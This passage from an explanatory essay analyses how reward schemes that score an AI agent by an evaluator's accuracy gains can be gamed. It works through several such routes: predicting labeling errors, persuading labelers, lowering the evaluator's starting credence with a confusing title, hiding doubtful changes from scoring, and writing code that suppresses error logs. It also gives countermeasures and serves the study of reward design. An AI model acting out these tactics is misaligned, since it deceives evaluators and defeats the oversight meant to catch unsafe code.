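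The correction makes the gains noisier. The difference between the corrected gains for the two labels is the original difference divided by $1-e_1-e_0$. Here it grows from 0.40 to 0.67. If both error rates were 40%, it would grow to 2, and the researcher would need many more reviews to get a reliable average. If the error rates add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

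Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without true answers, from how often two or three labelers agree. The method requires the labelers' errors to be independent given the true answer. But suppose all the labelers read the same persuasive explanation and always agree, calling 80% of changes safe when only 60% are. A researcher who uses the method and knows only that most changes are safe will conclude that 80% of them are and that the labelers never make mistakes.

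### Errors that the AI can predict or cause

The correction works only if the AI can't predict which labels will be wrong. Suppose the 30% of unsafe changes that labelers miss are exactly the ones with a dependency that a text search can't find, like the reconciliation job. The overall error rate is still 30%, but an AI that recognizes these dependencies can predict that the label will be "safe". Reassuring the evaluator about such a change earns 0.187 every time. Warning her, so that her credence falls from 0.6 to 0.2, earns −0.61. The same warning would have earned −0.48 without the correction, so here the correction increases the penalty for an honest warning.

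*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for an AI that answers questions directly. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict correctness from the labels. It could learn to say what is true or what the engineer would believe. The paper calls an AI that says what the engineer would believe an evaluation simulator. If the engineer's mistakes are random noise, honesty may still earn the highest reward. But the paper proves that if the mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that performs optimally in all circumstances will be an evaluation simulator.

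The second result applies even if every training label is correct. An AI that answers honestly and one that simulates the evaluation then earn the same reward, and they differ only later, on code that would fool the engineer. If the training method doesn't favor one capable AI over another, it may produce either.

Scoring rules don't remove this difficulty. They give an incentive to an agent that already wants a high score, whereas training shapes what the agent will do later, when nobody is scoring it. For the same reason, if developers reward an AI for an evaluator's measured accuracy, it could learn to move her judgments toward what the labelers will say.

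The second theorem shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not that this is likely. It also covers only methods that depend on the AI's behavior, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. In practice, a researcher who finds a pattern in the errors can fix some of them, for example by using a separate error rate for changes with hidden dependencies. But an AI that reads much more code than the labelers may find such patterns before they do.

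An AI can also cause labeling errors by persuading the labelers as well as the evaluator. The researcher assumed that labelers miss 30% of unsafe changes. If the agent's explanation makes them miss more, the penalty for misleading the evaluator shrinks. If they miss more than 72%, the agent earns a positive reward on average for misleading her.

### Raising the score without helping

An AI may also be able to choose questions on which it will do well. Band and colleagues found a mild example when they tested their model on biographies of 500 people and scored the claims it chose to make. This model was more accurate than another they had trained for factuality, partly because it made less precise claims. For example, a claim that someone worked in motor racing is more likely to be true than a claim about which team he joined in 1981.

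Vague writing didn't improve the AI's score during training, because someone else chose the question and a vague paragraph would not have helped the reader answer it. Setting the questions in advance prevents the simplest version of this problem, but the AI can still learn what people usually ask. If a company bases its questions on past failures, the AI can score well by explaining those risks and ignoring new ones. The company can add unusual questions, but only about dangers someone has already thought of.

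An agent can also avoid being scored on hard questions by ensuring that nobody observes the answers. If the company scores only the changes it deploys, an agent can keep doubtful ones out of the average by persuading the evaluator to reject them. The company can counter this by running a random sample of rejected changes in a copy of the system. This takes time, and the copy may lack the unusual data or heavy traffic that would have exposed a fault.

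The second way to raise the score is to lower the evaluator's starting accuracy. Suppose reading the code alone would give her a credence of 0.6 in a true claim, and the agent's explanation would raise it to 0.8, for a Brier gain of 0.12. If the agent first gives the code change a confusing title that lowers her credence to 0.3, and the researcher measures her starting belief only then, the gain from reaching 0.8 is 0.45. Subtracting losses in her accuracy from the agent's score, as well as adding gains, removes this advantage, but only if the researcher records her belief before she has seen any of the agent's work.

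Rewarding her final accuracy is simpler, as Band and colleagues did with their readers. Training doesn't need her starting loss if the agent can't affect it, because including it changes the size of the reward but not which message earns the most. The company still needs a baseline to know whether the agent helped. But after a year of writing most of the comments and documentation, the agent may have influenced the opinions of all her colleagues.

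The third way is to influence whoever supplies the true answers. Liu and Chen note that someone who knows the report that will determine their score always benefits from copying it. An agent that can control that report doesn't need to predict it. Researchers can hide the agent's explanation from the labelers, as Turtel and colleagues hid the forecasts from the system that determined the outcomes. But a labeler who judges the code will still read the names and comments the agent put in it.

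Scoring the agent against real outcomes instead of opinions helps only if the agent can't affect those outcomes. Lovén's guarantee assumes that nature determines the outcome and that the person scoring the agent observes it. An agent that predicts a change will cause no errors for a week can make the prediction come true by writing correct code, or by writing code that doesn't record its errors. The company could have a different team maintain the error logs, but it would also have to prevent the agent's code from controlling which errors are logged.
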